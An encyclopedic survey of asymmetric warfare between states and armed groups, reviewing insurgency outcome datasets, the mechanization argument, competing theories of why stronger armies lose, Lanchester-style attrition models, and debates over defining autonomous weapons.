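# Asymmetric Warfare Between States and Armed Groups in the Age of Automated Weapons

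## What counts as asymmetric warfare, and what is an automated weapon?

Asymmetric warfare is war between sides with very unequal military means. Usually one side is a state and the other is an armed group, meaning an organised force that fights for political ends and is not part of a recognised state's military. A drug gang falls outside this definition because it fights for money. The Houthis took Yemen's capital in 2014 and went on to govern much of the country's north, but they still count as an armed group because most other states recognise a rival government.

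Many of these wars are insurgencies. An insurgency is a prolonged struggle by an armed group against the authority that governs a territory, and its usual method is guerrilla warfare. Lyall and Wilson (2009) identify two elements of guerrilla warfare in *Rage Against the Machines*, a statistical study of insurgencies since 1800. Small, mobile groups make hit-and-run attacks and avoid direct battle where they can, and the movement tries to win the allegiance of at least some civilians. Guerrillas rely on civilians to feed them, join them and keep quiet when a patrol passes.

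Not every civil war is an insurgency, because both sides may field regular armies and meet in open battle, as the Union and the Confederacy did in the United States. Researchers disagree about which wars to group together. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's 2001 list of asymmetric conflicts draws on four types of war. Lyall and Wilson object to pooling types in this way, since what wins one type of war may not win another. Their own list includes only wars in which the non-state side adopted a guerrilla strategy. If a war had both guerrilla and conventional phases, as Vietnam did, they include it only if the guerrilla phase lasted longer. Some entries are still debatable, such as the Chinese civil war of 1945–49, in which the Communists won the last campaigns with large regular armies.

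Lyall and Wilson also require at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, so a revolt that the police crush in its first week never enters the data. Success rates from such a list describe groups that survived long enough to fight a war, and they probably overstate the chances of people who are only thinking of starting one.

### Fighting at home and fighting abroad

In a civil war, the state fights on its own territory. In a foreign intervention, a state sends forces into a war in another country and can withdraw them. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan, and neither government fell when its troops left. A government fighting its own population has nowhere to withdraw to, and its leaders may expect exile, prison or death if they lose, so it will usually accept far heavier losses before it gives in. Colonial wars fall between these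 two types. France governed Algeria as part of France, and about a million settlers lived there, but it withdrew in 1962.

In several of the best-known defeats of modern armies, the losing army was intervening in another country. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about what people can do against their own ruler.

A disempowered population has the most at stake in that question. These are people who cannot change their government by vote, wealth or office, so that revolt, or the threat of it, is their last means. An armed group differs from this population because it can claim to speak for them, take power and leave everyone else as powerless as before. The population can also gain something without a war, when a ruler who fears an uprising cuts a tax or frees prisoners. A list of wars leaves out concessions that prevented one. Rulers who make such concessions partly fear defection,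 which means soldiers or police refusing orders, deserting or changing sides.

### How scholars decide who won

Lyall and Wilson score each finished war as a win, a draw or a loss for the state. The state wins if it defeats the insurgency militarily and destroys its organisation, or if the war ends without political concessions. Their examples of state wins include Argentina's defeat of the ERP, a left-wing guerrilla group, in 1973–77 and the suppression of the Huk rebellion in the Philippines in 1946–51.

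In a draw, the state concedes some but not all of the insurgents' demands. In Colombia the M-19 movement gave up its weapons and became a political party. In Djibouti the Afar rebels of 1991–94 demobilised, and two of their leaders joined the cabinet. The state loses when it concedes all or nearly all of the demands, which can include independence or the removal of the country's leaders. By this definition, the United States lost in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Britain in Aden (1963–67).

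Lyall and Wilson leave battlefield results out of this, partly because reliable casualty figures are hard to get, but mainly because guerrilla war is a contest for the population's support, even if that support is passive. A state can win nearly every engagement and still lose the war, because the insurgents outlast it or because the prospect of another uprising forces it to bargain with an organisation it has already beaten. Insurgents who achieve little militarily can also win by influencing politics in the other side's capital, as the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, did in France.

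The coding also does not account for how a victory affected the people who lived through it. The Boer War of 1899–1902 counts as a British win, although British forces burned farms and held Boer families in camps where more than 20,000 died. The peace treaty also promised the Boers eventual self-government, and a different coder might have called the result a draw. Lyall and Wilson count each draw as a loss when they plot the share of wars that states won, so a falling line may partly reflect more compromises rather than more defeats.

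### The technology gap

The technology gap is the difference in how well two sides' equipment lets them find the enemy, strike, move and protect themselves. It makes more sense to compare these four abilities separately than to treat the gap as a single quantity, because a side can be far ahead in one and behind in another.

Strong armies most often fall short in finding the enemy. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was fully able to strike, and it had aircraft overhead and live intercepts of enemy radio traffic. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos gave permission to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

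An armed group that cannot defend its airspace may still be able to strike far inside a state's territory. The Houthis had no air force to keep Saudi jets away from their towns, but they hit oil facilities deep inside Saudi Arabia with drones and missiles. Air power can also limit a group's movement. In 2021, forces from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, advanced far enough to threaten the capital. They had little protection from air attack, and after the government acquired armed drones, strikes on their fighters and supply lines helped drive them back north.

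Mechanization, the degree to which an army relies on vehicles and machines instead of soldiers on foot, often protects soldiers but makes it harder for them to find enemy fighters. Lyall and Wilson measure it as the number of soldiers per motor vehicle, so a lower figure means a more mechanized army. Armies adopted vehicles after the First World War to move faster and survive heavier fire. But soldiers who arrive in armoured vehicles and bring their own food have little reason to talk to villagers. Lyall and Wilson argue that this worsens the identification problem, which is the state's difficulty in telling fighters from the civilians they live among. A camera several miles up can show a man on a road, but it may not show which side he is on.

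How well a side can find its enemy also determines how it can shoot. Aimed fire is fire at a located target. Area fire is fire into a place where a target may be, and if civilians live there, it will hit them too.

A countermeasure is anything that reduces the effect of a weapon, such as jamming, armour, dispersal or concealment. Some countermeasures are expensive, but dispersal and concealment cost almost nothing, which is one reason poor forces rely on them. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends to attack, divided by what the other side loses or spends to defend. If a $1,000 drone destroys a $100,000 truck, the ratio is 0.01. If the defender saves the truck by firing a $50,000 missile at the drone, the ratio is 0.02, and the defender has still spent fifty times as much as the attacker.

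### The steps of automation

An automated weapon is a weapon system in which machines do some of the sensing, target selection or attacking. The term is deliberately broad, and these weapons vary in how much of the work people still do. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS* that such weapons are not a recent invention.

At the low end of automation, a machine only senses and reports. Ukraine's armed forces use battlefield software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the country's east. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Delta now combines signals from arrays of acoustic sensors with drone video, commercial satellite images and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. People look at the result and decide what to do.

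A remotely piloted aircraft has no crew on board, but a remote crew still does almost all the work. One common type is the FPV drone, a small, cheap drone flown by a pilot who sees through its camera, often used as a one-way explosive. CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single FPV strike, including the pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. The aircraft also needs a continuous link to its pilot, and most drones of this kind are useless if jamming or terrain cuts the link. NATO sorts drones into three classes by weight. Class I is under 150 kilograms and includes FPV drones, Class II runs from 150 to 600 kilograms, and Class III covers everything heavier, including large armed aircraft such as the American Reaper.

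Targeting software proposes people or places to attack and leaves the decision to a human. The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as software built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal, permanent programme.

Some weapons guide themselves in the last seconds of flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone. Earlier versions could pursue a target on their own after losing the radio link, but an operator had already chosen that target and flown the drone until its final dive.

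An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy could do this from the early 1990s, but only against radar transmitters. Russia's V2U drone, in use since 2025, can reportedly choose among a wider range of targets.

Terminal guidance automates the end of a weapon's flight, and targeting software automates part of the choice of target. An army can have either without the other, so these steps do not quite form a single sequence. An army that combined the two and removed the person between them would have an autonomous weapon, even though nobody had called either part autonomous.

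### Where the line falls

An autonomous weapon differs from other weapons in that it selects its own targets, and governments have argued for more than a decade over what "selecting" means. The US definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, includes weapons that a supervisor can override, provided they can attack without further input. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A bill in the US Congress includes in that category systems that find and track possible targets by themselves and then point them out to a human.

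In September 2026, after years of talks in Geneva, 128 countries agreed on their own working description of lethal autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The description has no legal force, and a conference that November did not issue a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The chair of the United Nations expert group told delegates that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so what a weapon's designers intended makes no difference.

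The same machine can be classified differently under that reading and the Pentagon's. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Its users have reportedly had a human make the final decision on each attack, so Just Security classes it as semi-autonomous in practice. Under the UN chair's reading, it would seem to be autonomous however its users operate it. That test, based on capability, is harder to evade because an army can quickly change an operating procedure. It also covers many weapons that have never attacked anything without a human's approval.

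The UN chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers themselves have picked out, such as one particular formation. If people specify only a category, and the machine works out which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous. Just Security tests the American version of this rule with a swarm of drones sent against a formation of tanks that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or who would answer for a mistake. Guerrillas would be harder to identify than tanks, because they routinely scatter and then look like everyone else.

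CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs other weapons, if the software can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Targeting software would still fall outside this wider definition as long as a person makes the decision to attack. The definition sets no minimum for how long that person must examine a proposed target, or how much they must know about it, for their approval to count as a decision.

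## How often do armed groups beat modern armies?

States won about four in five of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and well under half afterwards, according to Lyall and Wilson's count of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. The great powers' share of wins fell from nearly 81 percent to 40 percent, and other states' share fell from 80 to 33 percent. The arrival of many weak new states cannot fully explain the decline, because the great powers' share fell almost as much.

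The other 60 percent of the great powers' later wars includes draws as well as wins for armed groups. Draws have become more common since the 1960s.

Lyall and Wilson found 105 cases from before 1900 and think they missed others, especially wars in which an army destroyed a rebel group along with its society. Adding those wars would raise the early success rate of states and make the decline steeper. They also excluded every war still unresolved at the start of 2006, so their list omits cases where a government had held off a rebellion for decades without winning or conceding anything.

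The wars also changed. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) point out in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* that many irregular wars before 1944 were colonial conquests. A European army seizing territory in 1880 was in a different political position from one trying to keep it in 1955. Lyall and Wilson defend the comparison by arguing that guerrilla warfare is an ancient method that does not depend on any particular technology. That is a fair point about tactics, but it does not address what the insurgents wanted or how long voters at home would support a war to deny it to them.

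### Other lists of wars

Arreguín-Toft (2005) found a similar trend in a different set of wars. His 197 conflicts since 1816 include conventional wars and urban revolts, and in each, one side had at least ten times the military power of the other. The stronger side won more often overall, but its share of wins fell over time, and fell faster after 1950. He attributes this to strategy. The stronger side won about 77 percent of the conflicts in which both sides took the same approach, and about 37 percent of those in which they took opposite ones, as when an army built for battle pursues guerrillas who avoid it. Lyall and Wilson object that these simple cross-tabulations don't control for terrain, type of government or differences in power above the tenfold threshold.

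*Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) reports a much better record for states. It sorts 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004 by how the two sides fought. States won 66 percent of irregular wars, in which lightly armed rebels face a regular army. Rebels won 11 percent, and 22 percent ended in draws. In conventional civil wars, where both sides had heavy weapons and held front lines, rebels won about 40 percent and states won 38 percent. Where both sides were poorly armed, half the wars ended in draws.

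In Lyall and Wilson's data, states won 45 of 135 guerrilla wars after 1945, or one third. Balcells and Kalyvas put the state's success rate at two thirds, although they took their outcome codes from Lyall and Wilson, with some adjustments, and used nearly the same definition of victory.

Most of the difference probably comes from which wars each study counted. Balcells and Kalyvas include only civil wars, while Lyall and Wilson also include wars against foreign occupiers, who do badly. For a population facing its own ruler, the less encouraging figure of 11 percent is more relevant.

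That figure may still be too low, because Balcells and Kalyvas classify each war by how the sides were fighting when it ended. Guerrillas who win after growing strong enough to capture artillery and hold a front line count as conventional rebels. Only twelve wars changed type in this way or another, but 11 percent of the irregular wars is only about nine rebel victories, so moving a few cases would change the result noticeably. Balcells and Kalyvas call their findings on outcomes less robust than the rest. When they used a second list of wars, which runs to 2008, states still won fewer conventional wars than irregular ones, but the rebels' advantage in conventional war was no longer statistically clear.

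They suspect that guerrilla warfare owes its reputation to a few famous victories, such as those in China, Cuba and Vietnam, and to how long such wars last. The irregular wars in their data lasted 113 months on average, against 40 months for conventional ones. Guerrilla warfare lets a weak group start a war and keep fighting, but that does not mean it will win. Civilians also fare worse in irregular wars. With other conditions at their average, the estimated probability of severe violence against civilians was 12 percent in an irregular war and 5 percent in a conventional one.

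### Why more vehicles might mean fewer victories

Lyall and Wilson's explanation for the decline starts with how armies got their supplies. Until the First World War, armies bought, requisitioned or looted most of them from the people around them. This was often brutal, but soldiers who had to find grain and fodder every day also learned the local language and found out who held power in a village and who was quarrelling with whom. They could use that knowledge to reward or punish particular people and to recruit local men against the rebels.

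A mechanized army cannot get fuel and spare parts from a village, so it depends on long supply lines and large bases. Driving, repairing and guarding its machines also leaves fewer soldiers to patrol on foot. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation". Soldiers who cannot tell who the rebels are will often punish the wrong people. Once villagers are as likely to suffer for staying out of the war as for joining it, the rebels may offer them more safety than the army does.

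Railways offer an early test because they let armies bring in supplies before trucks and tanks existed. States used railways in 22 of the 119 wars of the foraging era and did somewhat worse in those wars than in the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The main test covers 167 wars from 1918 to 2005. Lyall and Wilson divided armies into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before the war. The least mechanized had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized had 108 or fewer. States with the most mechanized armies were 50 percent less likely to win than those with the least mechanized, with terrain, distance, type of government and other factors held constant. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from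 7 to 89 percent.

For the wars after 1945, the estimated reduction is 61 percent, with an interval from 3 to 116 percent. No probability can fall by more than 100 percent, so the estimated size of the effect is not very reliable. Its direction is more reliable, because it held when Lyall and Wilson allowed for differences between decades and regions, and when they compared outright defeats with all other outcomes. The second check answers the concern that compromises alone produced the result.

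In the model, outside support for insurgents had a stronger influence than mechanization. A state's estimated chance of winning was 87 percent lower against insurgents who had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border than against insurgents who had neither. It was 59 percent lower for a state fighting as a foreign occupier than for one fighting at home. Mountains made no clear difference. A larger share of the world's military and economic power helped states before the First World War but had no clear effect afterward.

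Lyall and Wilson also found that states that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars after 1945, while the rest won 41 of 103. This is weaker evidence than the vehicle figures because it is based on what a state sent during the war, and governments send helicopters to wars that are large or going badly. France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam would have faced determined opponents even without helicopters.

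### Two divisions in northern Iraq

To test whether vehicles cut soldiers off from information, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that held neighbouring areas of Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers per vehicle and was the most heavily mechanized unit in the US Army. The 101st Air Assault Division had nearly 68 soldiers per vehicle, and most of its vehicles were unarmoured Humvees.

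The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th belonged to a task force of 35,000 soldiers that averaged 169 patrols a day, and the 4th's own patrols mostly stayed in their vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said that nobody can make contact with people at 20 or 30 miles an hour. Local informants gave the 101st no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January.

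The arrest records suggest how each division used its information. The 101st detained about eleven people a day, while the 4th detained 33 a day, nearly 10,000 over its tour. The Army's inspector general found that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, while the average for American divisions in Iraq was about 25 and the 4th had the highest known rate. The mayor of Sharqat, a small city split by the boundary between the divisions, asked the Americans to put the whole city under the 101st, but they refused.

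Contact with the population was dangerous. The 101st lost 84 soldiers and the 4th lost 34. A commander who wants to limit deaths in the short term has good reason to keep soldiers in their vehicles, even if that prolongs the war.

The comparison is limited evidence. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many Iraqi generals, while the 101st's area included Kurdish fighters who had sided with the Americans. One of the article's two authors had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and much of the internal data came from the 101st. A footnote reports that the 101st had 161 helicopters and the 4th had 96. If helicopters count as part of the mechanization that loses wars, these figures weaken the argument, because the 101st did better. The 101st's success also did not last. In November 2004, after a much smaller force had replaced the division,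 insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, the largest city in its former area.

### Does the mechanization argument hold up?

Later research gives mixed support to the idea that mechanized armies are more likely to lose to armed groups. Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, link mechanized armies to longer civil wars, as one would expect if such armies struggle to find their enemies. However, longer wars do not necessarily end in defeat, and Smith and Toronto (2010) rejected the link between mechanization and defeat altogether.

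*Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) tested whether governments' armies kill more civilians when they are more mechanized, as they might if mechanized armies know less about whom they are fighting. It used data from 1989 to 2016 and compared each conflict with itself over time. It found no clear link between mechanization and the number of civilians whom government forces killed deliberately, or the number who died in combat. But as an army went from having no armoured vehicles to having nearly five per hundred soldiers, rebels killed an estimated 190 more civilians a year in one version of the analysis and 590 more in another.

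Mehrl's explanation is that armour leaves a government's army with less information but also makes it stronger, so more civilians cooperate without being forced. These two effects may cancel out, while rebels lose voluntary support and turn to coercion. This is plausible, but a cancelled effect looks the same in the data as no effect. A count of killings also misses other ways of punishing the wrong people, such as the 4th Infantry Division's arrests of thousands of Iraqis.

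Evidence from Iraq counts further against the idea that armour endangers civilians. Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, and Jacob Walden tracked American and British units by district and month from 2004 to 2008, and found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that crews behind armour can wait before firing. A soldier under fire in the open shoots back at once at places where the enemy might be, and may call in artillery, whereas an armoured crew has a steadier gun and a commander who can check the target first. Protection can therefore turn area fire into aimed fire. This depends on the soldiers wanting to spare civilians and the insurgents lacking modern anti-tank missiles.

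Their best case is Ramadi. When an American tank brigade arrived there in 2006, insurgents controlled most of the city and were making close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its armour to clear districts. As it gained control, it set up twelve outposts among the population and sent out more foot patrols. Violence fell steadily over nine months, but the brigade was not solely responsible, because Sunni tribes in the region were turning against the insurgents at about the same time.

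Ramadi is a problem for the strict version of Lyall and Wilson's argument, because a heavily armoured unit succeeded there at something they expect such units to do badly. But it succeeded partly by having its soldiers leave their vehicles, and Van Wie agrees that informants become decisive once the surviving insurgents are hiding among civilians. The number of vehicles per soldier seems to matter mainly as a rough guide to how much contact an army has with local people. Commanders can increase that contact without changing their equipment, but many would rather not because they risk casualties like those the 101st suffered.

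### The strength of the rebels, and the wars since 2005

In *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) collected yearly data on armed groups as well as armies, covering 247 groups from 1975 to 2014. They estimated how many fighters each group had, how many troops the government had committed against it, and whether it had secure shelter inside the country, meaning bases, hideouts or towns that the government was not seriously attacking.

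Shelter helped groups avoid defeat, but to win or gain concessions they generally needed a large force as well. Aronson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at guerrilla wars, where numbers should matter least if hiding among civilians is enough. They illustrate the results with four kinds of group.

| Armed group | Examples | Victory or concessions | Draw | Defeat or collapse | War continues |
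|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mostly secure shelter | Islamic State in Iraq after the US withdrawal; UNITA in Angola | 15% | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Medium-sized, contested shelter | Islamic State's forerunner in Iraq before the withdrawal; RUF in Sierra Leone | 8% | 13% | 15% | 64% |
| Small, mostly secure shelter | MFDC in Senegal; Hamas in Gaza, before the war that began in 2023 | 3% | 17% | 11% | 69% |
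| Weak, little shelter | Tripura National Volunteers in India; the later Lord's Resistance Army | 6% | 26% | 52% | 17% |

*Estimated chance of each outcome in a given year, from Aronson and colleagues. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

If these chances stayed the same every year, a large, well-sheltered group would eventually win or gain concessions about 60 percent of the time, and a small group with equally good shelter about 10 percent of the time. By these estimates, merely surviving is a poor strategy. Among groups that lasted at least a year, those that fought longer did not get better terms.

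An armed group's size may be partly a result of its success, since people join groups that look likely to win. The estimates of force size are also rough, and the researchers filled gaps by assuming steady change between known figures. Still, the findings conflict less with Lyall and Wilson's than they first appear to. A state's total power did little to predict the outcome of its guerrilla wars after 1918, but states never use most of that power against the rebels. India, for example, has well over a million soldiers but has typically sent between 15,000 and 100,000 to fight any one insurgency.

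Aronson and colleagues label outcomes differently from the older studies. They count a settlement with concessions as a success for the rebels, where Lyall and Wilson would often call it a draw. If a group stops fighting and gets nothing, Lyall and Wilson count a win for the state, while Aronson and colleagues count a draw unless the group was too badly damaged to continue. Rebel success was uncommon even under Aronson and colleagues' broader definition. By far the most common outcome was that the fighting died down, usually without any concession from the government.

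The data that run past 2005 therefore give little sign that armed groups have begun to win most of their wars. Balcells and Kalyvas noted a rise in government victories in the years before they wrote. Whether a group counts as successful can also depend heavily on when researchers count. In 2002, the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in the north of Sri Lanka, had a ceasefire and controlled territory in practice. They looked like successful rebels then, but the army destroyed them in 2009.

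All of these datasets end before two major rebel victories. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and a coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus in December 2024. Both forces had many thousands of fighters and had held territory for years. The governments' foreign protectors had withdrawn or were busy elsewhere, and much of each army stopped fighting before the capital fell.

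## Why can the better-armed side lose?

Scholars disagree about why an army with more of every weapon can still lose. It may have too little reason to keep fighting, the wrong strategy, too little information about its enemy, or no way to stop supplies from reaching that enemy across a border. These explanations can all be partly true of the same war, but they differ on which wars a state should be expected to lose and on how much hope there is for people who want to overthrow their own government.

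### Unequal stakes

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 men there and lost. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains such defeats by what each side had at stake. France was occupying Vietnam and the Vietnamese could not invade France, so the war was total for the Vietnamese but limited for France. French governments faced competing demands for the money and soldiers the war required. As the war went on, more people questioned what France was gaining from it.

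In this theory, battles matter mainly through their effect on politics at home. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 percent of France's forces in Indochina, but it left the government politically unable to send more troops. France also left Algeria, even though its troops had broken up the FLN's network in the capital and the FLN never regained the military initiative. The torture that had helped win the Battle of Algiers turned some French people against the war, although Mack thinks the war's burden on the French themselves mattered more.

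An army that spreads out to hold territory becomes thin enough for guerrillas to attack, but concentrating its forces leaves the rest of the country to them. More troops would help in the field, but they would not solve the problem because they would also add to the war's burden at home.

Mack therefore expects a strong state to lose if the war is long and its own survival is not at risk. He expects dictatorships to hold out longer, because only people inside the regime can object. When he was writing, Portugal, a dictatorship, was still fighting in Africa years after France and Britain had given up most of their colonies. He argued that its ruling elite was already divided over the wars. In April 1974, before the article appeared, Portuguese officers overthrew the regime, and the African colonies soon became independent.

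A population facing its own ruler can take little hope from Mack's theory, because he classes civil wars in which each side fights for survival as total wars for both.

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) objects that a state's power does not determine how much it cares about winning a war. Britain fought two small Boer republics because it believed that controlling the Cape protected the sea route to India, and that the empire depended on India. He adds that unequal stakes cannot explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. Mack's partial answer is that in early colonial wars, defenders such as the Sudanese at Omdurman met European armies in the open and lost before much opposition could form in Europe. But that answer makes the outcome depend on how the weaker side fights.

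### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides choose the same strategic approach. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, and an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to continue. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. He counts bombing as barbarism if it continues after leaders have good reason to think it is not working. If both sides choose the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage and it should win quickly. If they choose opposite approaches, the war drags on and the weaker side should win.

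| Stronger side | Weaker side | Expected winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Stronger | US forces against regular North Vietnamese units, 1965–69 |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weaker | US forces against guerrillas in South Vietnam, 1965–73 |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weaker | US bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Stronger | Russia against the Murids of the Caucasus, 1830–59 |

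*The four pairings in Arreguín-Toft's theory, with his examples.*

North Vietnam's leaders adapted in a way that fits the theory. They studied their early battles with American forces, concluded that their regular units would lose nearly all such fights, and shifted more resources to the guerrilla war. Units that still fought in the open tried to get so close to the Americans that aircraft and artillery could not help.

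In Arreguín-Toft's data, conflicts in which the two sides took opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for other conflicts. But he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so part of the link between long wars and defeat comes from how he defined a loss.

The theory also explains little of the long decline in states' success. The two sides used opposite approaches in 6 percent of his conflicts in 1800–49 and 22 percent in 1950–98. The stronger side's success rate was about 40 points lower in such conflicts, so that increase would reduce its overall success rate by only about six points. In Lyall and Wilson's list of wars, which differs from his, the great powers' success rate fell by about 40 points.

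The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that guerrilla warfare is a reliable weapon of the weak. Guerrillas leave their homes and families undefended, so they depend on the enemy's restraint. When Britain captured the first Boer capital in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Their faith in British civility decided the matter in favour of guerrilla war, and the deaths in the British camps followed.

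### Information from civilians

Another explanation is that the state struggles to tell fighters from civilians. *Wars of None* (Meserole, 2018) summarises a theory from *Small Wars, Big Data*, a book by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro. They see an insurgency as a contest over information more than over territory or ideology. The state tries to persuade or frighten civilians into identifying fighters, and the insurgents try to keep them quiet. Aid, such as a new clinic, and violence, such as a massacre, can both be attempts to influence whether civilians inform.

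In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas argued that people tend to cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live, because that side can protect or punish them. Their sympathies may matter less than who is in control, or may change to favor that side. If he is right, a patrol that leaves at dusk will learn little even in a friendly village, because the insurgents may come back at night.

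On this theory, a state should do well where people can inform safely, and extra weapons should help little where they cannot. The 101st Division's rising number of tips in northern Iraq fits the theory, as does evidence that mobile phones reduced insurgent violence there by making it safer to inform. Unlike Mack's explanation, the theory applies just as well to a government fighting at home. It also means that an armed group could lose its protection if the state learned to identify its members without informants. Meserole suggests mass surveillance might eventually make this possible.

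### Shelter and supplies from outside

According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need civilian support and a refuge that the state cannot easily attack, such as a forest, a mountain range or a border area. Outside backing can replace some of what the population provides. Mack notes that North Vietnamese forces on the Ho Chi Minh Trail drew their supplies from outside and could hide in uninhabited country. Hazelton writes in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017) that groups that sell gems or timber also need little popular support to succeed.

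If outside help is decisive, a group's chances of winning should fall when a neighbour closes the border or a sponsor stops paying, even if conditions in the villages stay the same. Lyall and Wilson's results strongly support this explanation, since foreign aid combined with a refuge reduced a state's chances of winning more than mechanization did. But sponsors may prefer groups that already look capable of winning, which would make their help seem more important than it was.

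The weaker side does not always need outside help to win. In Arreguín-Toft's data, weaker sides without outside support were three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite strategies as when they used the same one. Isolated groups can also survive for a long time. Britain took twelve years to defeat the guerrillas in Malaya, whom *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton, 2021) describes as small, isolated and unpopular.

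### The mathematics of hiding

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. In his model of aimed fire, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. Deitchman changed one side of the model in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). His soldiers, S, are visible, and his guerrillas, G, are hidden:

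dS/dt = −aG

dG/dt = −bSG

The first equation gives the rate at which the state loses soldiers. The guerrillas use aimed fire, so each one hits a fixed number of soldiers, a, per day. The second equation has an extra G because the soldiers have only area fire, so their hits depend on both how many soldiers are firing and how many guerrillas there are to hit. As the guerrillas become fewer, more of the soldiers' fire hits nothing.

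Dividing the first equation by the second gives dS/dG = a/(bS), which rearranges to bS dS = a dG. Integrating both sides shows that bS² − 2aG stays the same throughout the fight. If this quantity is positive, the soldiers win, and if it is negative, the guerrillas win. The sides are even when bS² = 2aG.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 guerrillas, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.0000002. Then S² = (2 × 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.0000002 = 100,000,000, so the state needs 10,000 soldiers to match them. On the first day, the 1,000 guerrillas hit ten soldiers, while the 10,000 soldiers hit two guerrillas.

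Now suppose that the state can locate its targets and aim as well as the guerrillas can. The second equation becomes dG/dt = −aS, and S² − G² stays constant. This is Lanchester's original model with equal effectiveness. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) works through the general form. In this case, the state needs only 1,000 soldiers.

| What the soldiers can do | Soldiers needed to match 1,000 guerrillas |
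|---|---|
| Area fire only | 10,000 |
| Area fire, twice as deadly | About 7,100 |
| One tenth aimed fire, the rest area fire | About 3,000 |
| Aimed fire only | 1,000 |

*Calculated from the values above. Aimed fire is as effective as the guerrillas'.*

This army gains far more from locating targets for a tenth of its fire than from doubling the deadliness of its weapons. To get by with 1,000 soldiers through firepower alone, it would have to make its unaimed fire a hundred times as deadly. The guerrillas can also easily offset added firepower by spreading out. Niall MacKay shows in *Lanchester combat models* (2006) that the strength of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area the enemy occupies, so guerrillas who spread over twice the area cancel a doubling of firepower.

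Dispersal, the guerrillas' main countermeasure, becomes dangerous for them once the state can find them, unless they can regroup quickly. If 1,000 guerrillas split into ten groups of 100, and 1,000 soldiers locate the groups and attack them one after another, the soldiers destroy all ten and lose only about 51 of their own. If the guerrillas had stayed together, they would have fought the soldiers to a draw.

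Deitchman concluded that guerrillas who attack could beat a larger, better-armed regular force. The regulars could still win with suitable weapons, tactics and unit sizes, but he thought it would be extremely difficult to reduce the large numerical advantage that governments had needed to win.

### When fire creates new fighters

In Deitchman's model, the number of guerrillas can only fall. In 2009, Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the Naval Postgraduate School published a model in which guerrillas can also recruit. When the army has poor information, it hits civilians, and some of the people this angers join the insurgency.

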